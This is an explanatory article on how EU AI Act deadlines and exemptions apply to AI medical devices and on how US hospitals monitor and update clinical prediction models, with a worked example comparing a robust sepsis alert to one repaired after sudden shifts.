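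Most medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*. The act requires manufacturers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, in addition to the monitoring EU device law already requires. The act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety laws, which include medical devices.

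Those duties could still shrink. CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the European Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already contains similar ones. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period that covers further units of a system if the manufacturer lawfully put at least one unit of the same type and model on the market before the deadline. Under the act, a significant change in design ends this exemption, which could discourage manufacturers from making major repairs to old models.

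### How many hospitals monitor their models?

In 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals that used machine learning reported evaluating and monitoring models after introducing them, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. From 2023 to 2024, the share that checked the accuracy of most or all of their models rose from 62.6% to 70.7%, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

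These figures probably overstate how many hospitals would notice a failing model in time. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes a survey that asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI had been through each kind of check. The answers don't show how often a hospital runs these checks, how many cases it reviews or what it does about a bad result.

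Hospitals also depend on their suppliers to fix models. In a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* found that 66% used predictive AI. 74% got predictive models from the company that supplies their records software, and 55% had built some themselves. A hospital can usually change the threshold of a bought model or switch it off, but it may need the supplier to retrain it. Epic, however, lets hospitals fine-tune its sepsis model.

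### When is updating enough?

The answer depends partly on how often conditions change and how long it takes to update the model. Suppose a hospital with 30 sepsis cases a week can choose between two alerts. The first catches 60% of cases in normal conditions but only 40% after a sudden change. The second, trained for harder conditions, catches 58% before the change and 55% after it. The second alert misses 0.6 more cases than the first in a normal week, but 4.5 fewer each week after a change until the hospital updates the first.

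| Time needed to notice and repair | The second alert misses fewer cases overall if changes come more often than every |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 68 weeks |
| 1 year | 8.5 years |

A hospital that gets reliable outcomes within days can therefore depend mostly on updating its model, unless conditions change very often. For a model that predicts whether cancer will return within five years, even rare changes can justify protecting against them in advance.

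Updating works better when change is gradual. If sensitivity fell by one percentage point a month, successfully updating the model every six months would keep the average loss to about 3 points, even if the hospital never detected the drift. Kopanitsa's systems lost calibration over months, which leaves time for such updates. A new scanner or a change in laboratory units can make predictions wrong overnight, so the hospital should test the model before switching.

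The severity of a missed case doesn't affect the comparison in the table, because both alerts make the same kind of mistake. Severity matters when the errors after a change are worse than the everyday errors that protection causes. Software that sets drug doses could give a fatal overdose on the first day after a change in units, so it needs dose limits and unit checks from the start, even if the hospital could repair the model by the next morning.
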